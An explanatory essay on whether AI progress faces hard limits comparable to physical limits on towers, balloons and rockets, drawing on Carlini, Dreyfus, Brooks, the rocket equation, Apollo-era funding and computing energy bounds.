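# Does current AI technology face limits like the physical limits on space travel?

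## The Moon comparison and the reply to it

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that today's methods will keep improving until machines can do most of people's intellectual work. A common objection compares this to trying to reach the Moon by building towers. The builders make progress because each tower is taller than the last, but they will never reach the Moon. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) replied that physical laws prevent a tower from reaching the Moon, but no such law exists for language models, the AI systems on which most of these forecasts rest.

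The objection is about sixty years old and was first made about programs quite unlike today's, so it helps to begin with how today's programs work.

### How language models work

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. These weights make up most of the network's parameters. PaLM, a large Google model that Carlini at first dismissed as a cute toy, had 540 billion parameters.

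A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To produce a paragraph, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Training sets the parameters, which start out as random numbers. The training software feeds the network a passage from a huge collection of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results instead of for matching a text. Carlini describes how this worked for r1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek gave an earlier model many hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever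 it had done when it got the answer right, and less of whatever it had done when it got the answer wrong.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scaling means improving a model by using more compute, data or parameters with broadly the same method. In the Moon comparison, scaling corresponds to making the tower taller.

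A network does only a bounded amount of arithmetic for each token, but a model can put more computation into an answer by writing more tokens before it gives one. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and each line of it becomes input for the next. Carlini notes that developers have trained "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, to write hundreds or thousands of these tokens before they answer.

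The dispute is about capability, meaning the tasks an AI system can complete, regardless of what happens inside it. A ceiling is a level of capability that a system cannot pass under stated conditions. Some critics prefer to argue about whether machines understand anything. Carlini sets that question aside with the example of the chess program Stockfish, which clearly plays better than any human, whether or not it understands chess.

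### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) surveyed early AI programs that played games, solved problems, translated languages and recognised patterns. He reported much the same pattern in each area, with dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, the chess program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

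Five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary. To explain what went wrong, Dreyfus cited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had reviewed the work. Researchers had solved many problems in the first year, and many researchers concluded that a working system was close. According to Bar-Hillel, the solved problems were "indeed many but just the simplest ones". The few that remained were the hard ones, so researchers could not judge from the number of solved problems how far away the goal was.

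Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited an anthology of the field's early papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first person to climb a tree could report "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". He changed the ending to "toward reaching the moon" in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), the book that grew out of the paper, and White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, cites a later version in which the climber is a monkey. By 1972 astronauts had reached the Moon. Dreyfus added that flight to the Moon had still been science fiction when the hopes for machine translation were new, but that machine translation was the one that had still not been achieved.

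This mistake is called the first-step fallacy, which he later credited to Bar-Hillel. Calling an achievement a first step assumes that there is a last step and that the steps in between are like the first.

The argument is logically sound but fairly weak. It shows that early progress is not enough to predict success, but not that the climber will fail. Showing that would require evidence about the limits of the method, such as how high trees can grow.

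Dreyfus saw the gap and offered two explanations for a slowdown. Researchers might be on a continuum, like a vehicle approaching the speed of light, where each further gain takes more energy than the last. Or they might face a discontinuity, like the man in the tree, where extra effort is useless and only a different technique will work. He argued for the discontinuity, and his best evidence came from chess. MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), once spent fifteen minutes on a single move and considered 26,000 alternatives, while a human player considers 100 or perhaps 200. In his account, the human has a background awareness of the whole board, "zeroes in" on the interesting part, and only then counts out moves. A program that can only count out moves would be overwhelmed by the exponential growth of possibilities.

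Dreyfus turned out to be wrong about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by relying on enormous amounts of search, the method that was supposed to run out. He has a much better case in translation, where hand-written rules never worked well for general use, and the useful systems came from statistical methods and then from neural networks. Both fields had shown the same pattern of early success and later trouble, but faster hardware and better search were enough to rescue the original approach only in chess.

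Seymour Papert had already objected along these lines in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long and angry MIT memo. He wrote that the failure of one algorithm does not show that a problem is unsolvable. Even if the failures did show that the tasks were beyond the computers of the day, Dreyfus had not considered whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert also found Dreyfus's claim about limits too vague. Computers of course have limits, since they cannot draw a round square, but neither can people. Learning that more significant limits exist somewhere would have no bearing on research "without a statement of where the limits are". Papert also reported that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess.

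The point about size has held up well. It is a reason to try the bigger machine, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will be big enough.

Critics still point to the first-step fallacy in claims about AI, long after the programs that first prompted the criticism. In Discover Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complained that people often describe an advance on one specific task as "a first step" towards more general AI. Bergstrom and West make the same criticism of claims about language models in *The First-Step Fallacy*. They open with a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, of systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, then mock the refrain that whatever the models cannot do yet, they will only get better.

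### Brooks's aeroplane

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, an essay of about 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks offered what he called a more sophisticated version of the old story about ladders to the Moon. He compared AI research from 1956 onwards to getting people into the air in balloons, kites and gliders. He compared deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the arrival in aviation of a sufficiently light and powerful engine.

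The comparison is deliberately generous to AI. Aircraft transformed war within four decades and then trade and travel, and he expects AI to have effects on that scale. He also expects deep learning to look in retrospect the way a 1910 aeroplane looks now. In his comparison, however, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. A hundred years of improvements to the aeroplane's basic architecture will not get anyone there, because the trip needs rockets, which use "a different set of principles, equations, and methodologies".

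He then adds a twist that earlier versions lacked: "We don't yet know how deep is our gravity well." The gravity well is the pull that a rocket has to overcome to leave its planet. For planets of the same density, mass grows with the cube of the radius R, while the pull of a given mass weakens with the square of the distance from the centre. Surface gravity g is therefore proportional to the radius:

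g = (4/3)πGρR

where G is the gravitational constant and ρ the density. Double the Earth's diameter and gravity doubles, and Brooks thinks that today's chemical rockets would then probably fail to get people into orbit. At four times the diameter, 32,000 miles instead of 8,000, chemical rockets might never be enough, since the propellant a rocket needs rises exponentially with the speed it has to reach. AI researchers do not know which of these planets they are standing on. Two hundred years ago, he points out, nobody could have given a convincing argument either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon.

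Brooks says openly that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them, so the analogy illustrates his view and should not count as separate evidence for it. He also says that nobody knows how hard the trip is, yet writes in the same essay that we "surely know" winged aircraft will not make it. Real winged aircraft cannot reach the Moon because wings need air, and the air runs out. Brooks does not name anything that current deep learning networks depend on and that would similarly run out before they reach human level.

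A reader raised a different problem in a comment under the essay: the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while the space between today's AI and human-level AI is full of interesting and useful things. That seems right if capability means the tasks a system completes. An AI system most of the way to human level can do most of the work, whereas an aeroplane at its maximum altitude can do none of the work that requires reaching the Moon.

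### Carlini's reply, step by step

Carlini once held the view he argues against, and has publicly changed his mind. In talks from about 2018 to 2021, he treated language models as toys with no practical use. He thought a system trained to predict the next token would stay coherent for a few paragraphs at most, and he was fairly certain it would never build an internal model of the world. He disclosed that he was about to join Anthropic, which sells language models, and said he had no inside information when he wrote.

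He begins with the sceptics' case. A tower gets closer to the Moon but cannot reach it. A hot-air balloon is a wholly new approach and goes far higher, but it cannot reach the Moon either. Eventually somebody works out rockets. On this view, AI may have the same history. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. No such machine appeared. Researchers moved on to expert systems, which applied symbolic rules, but these did not produce general intelligence either. The sceptics see no reason why deep neural networks should be different.

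He replies that physics limits how high towers and balloons can go, but for language models "No such physical law exists". Instead, people have repeatedly named a limit, given reasons why no language model will pass it, and named another when one did. In autumn 2024, some people said that language models had plateaued at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Then o1, o3 and r1 showed that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could improve it further. He allows that the next proposed limit may be real, though it may also be passed as the others were.

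So he asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down now a specific thing that a language model will never do, and to admit error if one does it. This is a good test of critics, because without it they can revise the claimed limit after any result, and a forecaster who has seen several such revisions will reasonably start to discount the next claim. It is less good as a test of whether a limit exists, because people can be right that there is one without knowing where it is.

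Carlini is unsure who bears the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that a magic box can do everything a human can do, only better, surely has to show that such a box is possible, and "you can't prove that it's impossible" is no argument. But if somebody has shown a scaling trend across six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) and says it will hold for three more (a factor of a thousand), the doubter may have to explain why it won't. He does not resolve this. A sensible way to divide the burden would be to accept the trend as sufficient evidence for a modest extrapolation of the quantity it measures, and to ask for separate evidence when somebody moves from that quantity to "anything a human can do".

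People who cite the reply tend to leave out that its author still expected trouble. He believed that "something fundamental" would get in the way of exponential growth in language models' capabilities, but he admitted to having "no earthly idea" what it would be, so he could not meet his own test of naming the line. He based his belief only on the experience that engineers usually run into unforeseen problems when they scale something across many orders of magnitude. Papert would have said that such a belief is useless to a researcher, but it can still help a forecaster, who has to allow for obstacles that nobody has identified.

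### What "no physical law" can mean

This reply depends mostly on its sentence about physical law, which has at least three readings. It could mean that nobody knows of a law that would stop language models short of human level, that no such law exists, or that physical laws do limit language models, but only at levels far above those in dispute.

People easily slide from the first reading to the second, and Brooks's remark about the state of knowledge two hundred years ago shows why that is a mistake. In about 1820, nobody knew of a law that kept chemical rockets from reaching the Moon. Whether they could reach it already depended on the energy in chemical fuels and the depth of the Earth's gravity well, which happened to make the trip possible. On a planet four times as wide, people with the same knowledge could have said just as truthfully that they knew of no such law, yet their chemical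 rockets might never have left. People can be ignorant of a limit whether or not it exists, so their ignorance can't show which is the case, and it doesn't help the sceptic either.

Taken literally, the second reading is false. Language models run on physical machines that use energy and have finite memory, and they are subject to the same mathematical limits as everything else.

Only the third reading would justify real confidence, and it requires estimates of the limit and of human level on the same scale. Carlini argues this way about one limit. He wrote in 2025 that a language model can process only a few hundred thousand tokens at once, so it is not a fully general computer in the mathematical sense. The same is true of a laptop, which also has finite memory, and people don't consider that a problem. He makes no such comparison for the broader claim. He says that he has no evidence that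 a limit exists and no idea what it would be, so his statement fits the first reading. On that reading, the statement is true as far as anyone has shown. It answers a critic who claims to know that language models must fail, and it supports his wide error bars, but it does not support a forecast that the models will succeed.

### Limits of the method, of resources and of the task

"Limit" also has different senses that need to be separated. The tower faces a limit of the method, which holds for one technique but which another technique could pass. Carlini gives the example of early computers, which ran on vacuum tubes. A computer with a million vacuum tubes per square inch is physically impossible, but after engineers invented the transistor, that limit no longer mattered for building faster computers.

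A resource limit stops progress when energy, chips, data or money runs out. If developers use up the text worth training on, for example, progress may stall even though the method would still work with more. Similarly, human flights to the Moon stopped in 1972 even though the rockets still worked.

A limit of the task applies to any solver, regardless of its intelligence or method. Dreyfus mentions tic-tac-toe, for which a programmer can write a program that always wins or draws. A superintelligence could do no better than that program against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

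A limited method, a shortage of resources and an impossible goal can be hard to tell apart, because in each case performance rises and then goes flat. A reader cannot tell from the graph alone whether to look for a new technique, raise more money or stop trying. The Moon comparison concerns only the method. A critic who argues that the data will run out, or that some goals are unreachable for anyone, may well be right, but is making a different argument that needs different evidence.

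The human brain is strong evidence that a machine could have human-level intelligence, because it is a physical object that obeys the same laws as everything else and has human-level intelligence by definition. Rockets have similarly shown that the Moon can be reached, but none had arrived there before 1959, whereas brains could be studied before anyone built a computer. The best-known sceptics accept that human-level machine intelligence is possible. Dreyfus had no doubt that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent. In the earlier paper, Dreyfus had said that the hardest areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and that the only existing prototype was the brain. Brooks also implies that it is possible when he says that we need to invent something else and that it will take a long, long time.

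The main remaining dispute is whether the current method can reach human level and, if it can't, how long a better one would take to find. The brain is weaker evidence on these questions. It learns from far less text than a language model does, it has a body, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape it. The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can reach human level, but not whether a neural network trained on text and then on its own successes can, or how far beyond human level any arrangement can go.

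## What stops a spacecraft: physical law and money

Carlini points out that engineers can work out how high a tower or a balloon will go, and why it will go no higher, before anyone builds one. They need the strength of a material or the density of the air, plus some fairly simple mathematics. But spaceflight also slowed down for reasons that no physicist could have calculated, and he uses this as a warning about AI.

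### Why towers and balloons fall short

Every layer of a tower carries the weight of everything above it. In a straight-sided column of height h, the pressure on the bottom layer is ρgh, where ρ is the density of the material and g is the strength of gravity. The column fails when that pressure reaches σ, the pressure that crushes the material, so its greatest possible height is

h = σ / (ρg)

The width of the column does not appear in the formula because a thicker column has more material to bear the load, but the load grows in the same proportion. The Open University's *5.2 Material comparisons* puts the greatest height for ordinary brick at just over 3.5 kilometres. A hanging rod of mild steel breaks under its own weight at almost 4 kilometres, and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away.

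A builder can beat the 3.5 kilometres by making the tower wider towards the bottom. The trouble is that the added material also has weight, which needs more material below it, and so on down. If P is the load at the top, the weight of the tower is

W = P(e^μ − 1), where μ = ρgh/σ

so the weight grows exponentially with height. The novelist Neal Stephenson once asked the structural engineer Keith Hjelmstad whether anyone could build a steel tower 20 kilometres tall. In Project Hieroglyph's *Structural Design of the Tall Tower* (2014), Hjelmstad used this formula for a first estimate. Holding up a load as heavy as the Burj Khalifa, the 830-metre skyscraper in Dubai, would take about 5 million tonnes of the best steel, ten times the weight of the load. That sounds surprisingly affordable. At 100 kilometres, the customary edge of space, the same formula and the same steel give about 80 billion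 tonnes, or some forty years of the world's steel production.

The formula also leaves out wind and buckling. When Hjelmstad's team included them, the 20-kilometre tower needed around 250 million tonnes of steel and a base covering 25 square kilometres. He still called the tower possible in theory and said its feasibility was more a question of human will.

A tapered tower therefore has no maximum height, but it soon becomes absurdly expensive as it gets taller. Landis and Cafarelli (1999), in *The Tsiolkovski Tower Re-Examined*, conclude that a tower from the ground into space is possible, with a mass that depends on the ratio of its material's strength to its density. According to the National Space Society's *Geostationary Tower*, a steel tower reaching geostationary orbit would need more mass than the Earth has. That orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, less than a tenth of the way to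 the Moon.

The plan would fail even with an unbreakable material, because the tower would turn with the Earth once a day, while the Moon takes about a month to orbit. The top of the tower would sweep past the Moon at roughly 27 kilometres per second.

Balloons face a stricter limit. A balloon rises as long as it weighs less than the air it pushes aside, and the air gets thinner with height. A balloon made of any material would get no lift where there is no air.

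In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy (1903) considered a small balloon that had to lift one kilogram of instruments to 27 kilometres, where the air is about a fiftieth as dense as at the ground. Its gas would expand to fifty times its original volume, and each square metre of the envelope could weigh only 10 grams, compared with 50 grams for cigarette paper. A far larger balloon could use a thicker envelope, but he thought the result would be miserable for the expense.

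Materials have improved a great deal since then. *Ultra thin film balloon for flying high altitude* describes a balloon made of plastic film 3.4 micrometres thick, which reached 53.0 kilometres in 2002. In September 2013 the same team reached 53.7 kilometres, which JAXA, Japan's space agency, lists as the record for uncrewed balloons. The film on that flight was 2.8 micrometres thick and weighed under 3 grams per square metre. Eleven years of work and a film almost a fifth thinner had raised the altitude by 700 metres.

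Tsiolkovskiy had suggested 54 kilometres as a theoretical top of the atmosphere, but the figure's apparent accuracy was luck. He assumed that the air keeps cooling by 5°C per kilometre until it reaches absolute zero, and his later editors pointed out that the cooling stops at about 11 kilometres. His general argument against balloons was still sound.

He ruled out cannon as well, at least for passengers. A shell has to gain all its speed inside the barrel. If the gas pushes evenly, the apparent weight of everything inside the shell increases by a factor of

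h/L + 1

where h is the height it must reach and L is the length of the barrel. To reach 300 kilometres from a barrel as tall as the Eiffel Tower, about 300 metres, the factor is 1,001. Keeping it down to 10 would take a barrel 33 kilometres long. A rocket avoids the problem because it can spread its acceleration over minutes.

### The rocket equation

A rocket moves by throwing part of itself backwards. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass of gas, dm, at a speed u relative to the rocket. Momentum is mass times velocity, and the total cannot change unless something outside pushes. The forward momentum that the rocket gains must therefore equal the backward momentum that it gives to the gas:

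m dv = u dm

Each puff of gas adds a little speed, dv = u dm/m. A puff adds more speed late in the burn than early on, because by then the rocket is lighter. Summing all the puffs, from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁, gives

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv, or delta-v, is the total change of speed, and ln is the natural logarithm. Tsiolkovskiy published this in 1903, and NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* derives it in much the same way. Engineers usually want to know how much propellant a journey takes, so they turn the formula round:

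m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/u)

The left-hand side is the mass ratio. Each increase of u in the required speed multiplies the starting mass by about 2.7. Tsiolkovskiy wrote that a rocket with more fuel gains speed "ever more slowly, though without limit".

The exhaust speed u matters a great deal because it is in the exponent, and chemistry limits it. If all the energy from burning hydrogen in oxygen went into the exhaust's motion, the exhaust would leave at about 5.7 kilometres per second, and Tsiolkovskiy knew of no chemicals that would do better. Hydrogen engines reach a specific impulse of up to 450 seconds, which corresponds to an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second (Hippke, 2018, *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult*). After more than a century of engineering, this is roughly three-quarters of the limit Tsiolkovskiy calculated from heats of combustion.

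Reaching low orbit takes a delta-v of about 9.4 kilometres per second. The orbit itself accounts for about 7.8, and losses to gravity and air resistance account for the rest. Shortt (2017) notes that gravity is the larger loss, because a rocket climbing straight up spends much of its thrust holding itself up. Rockets therefore tip towards the horizontal as early as they can. A rocket whose thrust exactly matched its weight would hover until it ran out of fuel.

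With an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second, the mass ratio is

e^(9.4/4.4) ≈ 8.5

so about 88% of the rocket at launch has to be propellant. Real rockets are close to this. In Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, the summary of a talk by the astronaut Don Pettit, a rocket bound for orbit is 85 to 90% propellant and less than 2% useful payload. The tanks, engines and structure take up what remains.

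### Planets too big for rockets

Brooks guesses that chemical rockets would probably fail on an Earth with twice the diameter, and might never be enough on one with four times the diameter. The rocket equation lets us check this guess.

The speed of a low orbit is √(gR), where g is the planet's surface gravity and R is its radius. At fixed density, g is proportional to R, so the orbital speed is too. If the losses on the way up grow in the same proportion, doubling the radius doubles the delta-v. The mass ratio grows exponentially with delta-v, so doubling the delta-v squares the ratio, from 8.5 to about 72.

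| Diameter of planet (Earth = 1) | Delta-v to low orbit (km/s) | Mass ratio | Propellant share of launch mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 14.1 | 25 | 96% |
| 2 | 18.8 | 72 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 37.6 | about 5,100 | 99.98% |

No one can build a rocket that is 98.6% propellant, because the remaining 1.4% would have to include the tanks, the engines and the crew. Pettit put the limit at 96%. Live Science's *What If Earth Was 50% Bigger?* reports that he concluded people on a planet 50% wider than Earth could not get into space by rocket. If Pettit's limit is right, Brooks was too optimistic.

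But the rule treats the rocket as a single object that carries its empty tanks all the way up. Engineers avoid this by staging, which means stacking rockets and dropping each one when its fuel runs out. The delta-v of the stages adds up while their mass ratios multiply, so two stages with a ratio of 8.5 each can reach the same delta-v as a single stage with a ratio of 72.

Each added stage makes the rocket much heavier. Suppose that the tanks and engines of each stage make up 8% of its launch mass, including whatever it carries on top. A mass ratio of 8.5 leaves 11.8% of the launch mass at burnout, so 3.8% remains for the load. With two such stages, only 3.8% of 3.8% of the rocket's launch mass reaches orbit, so each tonne in orbit needs about 700 tonnes on the launch pad. A ten-tonne crew capsule would take a rocket of about 7,000 tonnes, a little over twice the 3,050 tonnes of the Saturn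 V, which sent the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. The real rocket would be heavier still, because stronger gravity would also call for more powerful and heavier engines, but it could be built, at great expense.

At four times the diameter, four such stages would need about 480,000 tonnes for each tonne they put into orbit, so Brooks's "might never be enough" seems fair.

Published estimates also put the limit higher than Pettit did. Hippke finds that chemical rockets can escape from rocky planets of up to ten times the Earth's mass. Brooks's double-width Earth would have eight times the mass, just within that limit. On a planet at the limit, a mission of Apollo's size would need a rocket of about 400,000 tonnes, which Hippke takes to be about as much as anyone could afford. *A Tether-Assisted Space Launch System for Super-Earths* (2018) finds it unlikely that chemical rockets alone could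 support a space programme on such a planet, but it treats reaching low orbit as achievable with current technology, at a mass ratio of 134.

These estimates use the same exponential equation but differ because they make different assumptions about what is practical: how light a tank can be, how many stages to stack and how much money to spend. So even in rocketry, where the theory is complete and more than a century old, the limit depends partly on judgements about engineering and cost.

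The limit also depends on the method of propulsion. Nuclear engines could in principle heat hydrogen and expel it much faster than any chemical engine expels its exhaust, which would reduce the exponent in the rocket equation. Hippke says developers abandoned nuclear engines for political reasons.

### The speed of light

Nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, because accelerating it to that speed would take infinite energy. In the terms used for AI, this is a limit of the task, since no better engine would remove it.

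Tsiolkovskiy missed the limit set by the speed of light when he wrote "without limit", but Albert Einstein did not publish special relativity until 1905. As far as anyone could then tell, a correct theory of rockets had no top speed.

The speed of light matters little in practice to spacecraft designers, because chemical rockets can reach only a tiny fraction of it. To reach even 1% of the speed of light, a chemical rocket would need a mass ratio (fueled mass divided by empty mass) of about 10^296, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

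### How the Moon landings ended

Physical law doesn't explain why people stopped going to the Moon. The Saturn V weighed about 68 times as much as the craft it sent there, which is roughly the ratio the rocket equation requires, and it worked. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, although the physics had not changed, and surviving Saturn V hardware is now on display to tourists.

By Carlini's figures, NASA's share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, when the agency began. It grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four, which would put it at about 4% in 1965. Within five more years it had halved, and it never recovered. Carlini says a sensible person in the mid-1960s could have looked at the growth and expected a Moon base within a few years, then people on Mars.

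His figures also show that funding began to fall well before the flights stopped. Most of the decline he describes came between 1965 and 1970, a period that includes the first landing. Anyone tracking achievements would have seen spaceflight at its most impressive while its funding was shrinking. Measuring funding as a share of the federal budget exaggerates the fall somewhat, because the budget was growing and even a fixed sum would have been a smaller part of it each year.

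He gives two reasons for the decline. The programme had used brute force to get results faster than 1960s technology could sustain, and "putting people on the moon does not make you money directly". Taxpayers will fund such a programme for a while and then ask what they are getting for it. This is a limit of resources, and physics matters only because it determines how much the programme costs. When he wrote in March 2025, nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972. NASA has been working on a return since the 2010s under its Artemis programme, which suggests that no law of nature ended the first one.

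Other parts of spaceflight kept improving. In *How Predictable is Space Exploration?*, Howell (2020) measures progress by how long spacecraft keep working, and estimates from fitted trends that this lifespan doubled about every 2.6 years for American spacecraft and every 3.7 years for Soviet ones. Lifespan matters a lot to owners of communications satellites, but it is an odd measure for someone who wanted a Moon base. Whether space technology "plateaued" therefore depends on which kind of progress a person wanted, and critics and enthusiasts of AI can likewise choose different measures.

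### Aircraft that could have gone faster

Aviation is a similar case. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on AI trends, Scott Alexander presents the airspeed record as a series of S-curves, each rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Propellers improved until they hit their limits, then jets took over. By his account, the last technology, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

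The speed is right, but the engine was not quite a ramjet. The American SR-71 spy plane, which set the record of about 3,530 kilometres per hour in 1976, used turbojets. A turbojet has a compressor, while a ramjet relies on its own forward motion to compress the incoming air. At high speed, ducts sent some of the SR-71's air around most of the compressor and straight to the afterburner, so the engine behaved partly like a ramjet, which is probably why it was described as one.

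More importantly, people had already flown faster than 3,530 kilometres per hour. In 1967, nine years earlier, William Knight reached about 7,270 kilometres per hour in the X-15, a rocket plane. The X-15 doesn't hold the usual record because it carried its own oxygen and was launched from under a bomber. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A, which did breathe air, flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound. The plateau therefore applies only to crewed, air-breathing aircraft that take off by themselves. Engineers could go faster, but nobody wanted to pay for a regular aircraft that did.

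This weakens the suggestion in Astral Codex Ten that a smart engineer could have worked out a 3,500-kilometre limit for ramjets, but it strengthens the other half of the explanation there, that a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step.

Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster at a much lower speed. When Boeing began developing the 747 in about 1965, airliners had been getting faster and bigger for years, and some people thought commercial space travel was close. The 747 was Boeing's second priority, after a supersonic airliner. Some sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747, and hardly anyone has flown supersonic. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, told this story in his talk *Web Design: The First 100 Years*, and Raffel (2026) retells it in *When will language models be good enough?*

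Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But supersonic flight makes a boom that people on the ground hate, and it burns a lot of fuel, which raises fares. Most passengers would not pay several times the usual fare to save a few hours.

Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, wonders whether language models are heading the same way. Many of their uses, such as finding a taco recipe, don't need a model that can settle conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to fix a small display bug. The model built a custom system to run the app and take screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He adds that smaller, downloadable models that run on modest hardware are reportedly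 approaching the best closed models of late 2025 in usefulness for coding.

This prediction seems plausible for much of the market, but it has a problem at the frontier. A faster airliner only gets passengers to the same city sooner, so the extra speed is worth no more than the hours it saves. A more capable model, however, can do things that a weaker one could not do at all. The taco cook has no use for a machine that settles open conjectures, but a mathematician does, and a drug company might pay a great deal for the equivalent in chemistry. Raffel's examples come from areas where models already work well, which is where one would expect further gains to be worth least.

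### Is AI's money like Apollo's?

Carlini thinks AI could stall the way Apollo did. He argues that language models have also improved through brute force. The most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later, an increase of about a thousandfold, or roughly fourfold a year. If a recession came or investors tired of the hype, spending would stop growing and progress would slow, even if the method could have gone much further.

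Unlike the Apollo program, AI companies have customers. Apollo's only funder was the US government, which got prestige and some science in return. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and access to their models, so a fall in public enthusiasm does not cut off their income the way a vote in Congress could cut off NASA's. Revenue from each useful model also helps pay for the next one, a source of funding that Apollo did not have for its later Moon landings.

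But revenue has to keep up with costs. Raffel cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the cost of training a leading model rises about fivefold each year. He also mentions leaked financial documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly 10 billion dollars, which he thinks raise worries about whether the company can sustain further scaling. The 10 billion figure is only a rough starting point, because leaked accounts are weak evidence and a company's total training bill is not the cost of one model.

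A starting figure of 10 billion dollars is good enough for a rough calculation, because with fivefold annual growth, starting from only 2 billion would delay the results by one year. From 10 billion, the figure reaches 50 billion after one year, 250 billion after two and 1.25 trillion after three. After five years it is about 31 trillion, around the size of the US economy.

So spending cannot keep growing at that rate for long, whatever happens to the technology. Revenue delays the slowdown, and a company whose products replaced a large share of human work could delay it longer than any government programme could. Carlini expected investors to put in tens to hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not the models improved massively, but he did not think they would go on to hundreds of billions or trillions unless the benefits to society and the financial returns were obvious by then. That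 seems like the right test for further spending, though Apollo never had a way to meet it.

A slowdown in AI spending would also do less damage than the spending slowdown that ended Apollo. Each Saturn V could fly only once, so another Moon landing needed another rocket. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy and keep running after the money for new training has gone. The compute needed for a given level of performance also keeps falling. It halves about every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Raffel quotes, so a fixed amount of compute goes about 2.8 times as far each year.

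If spending went flat and these savings continued, developers would gain a factor of 2.8 a year from efficiency alone, compared with about 14 when spending also grows fivefold a year. Both figures assume that a dollar keeps buying the same amount of compute. Progress would slow severely but not stop. The assumption that the savings would continue is doubtful, however, because researchers find many of them by running large, expensive experiments, which the same flat budget would have to cover.

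## What physics limits in computing and prediction

Physicists and engineers have calculated several limits on the machines that run language models, although some of their figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The implications for AI are harder to determine, because these limits apply to arithmetic, and nobody has a formula for calculating a model's capability from the amount of arithmetic it uses.

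### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases some heat. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder lost from the cell has to turn up somewhere else, and it turns up as heat in the surroundings. The smallest possible amount of heat per erased bit is

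E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, which would pay for some 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Landauer's bound applies to any machine that erases bits, whatever it is made of. A computer that never erased anything, and could in principle run every calculation backwards, would not be subject to it. Ordinary chips work very differently, since they lose most of the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches.

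*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient chips could become if they still use CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. The estimate starts from Landauer's bound and adds the further energy a working chip needs. Random heat would keep flipping a transistor that used only the minimum energy, so reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times more. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes about 30 switches in a very lean circuit and perhaps 3,000 in one with realistic overheads.

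The chip also has to charge its wires, which for each operation takes

E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (a measure of how much charge it takes up), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires and V is the voltage. Engineers have made almost no progress on C, which stayed at around 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Lowering the voltage helps a great deal because of the square, but Ho and colleagues doubt that practical chips can go below about 0.1 volts.

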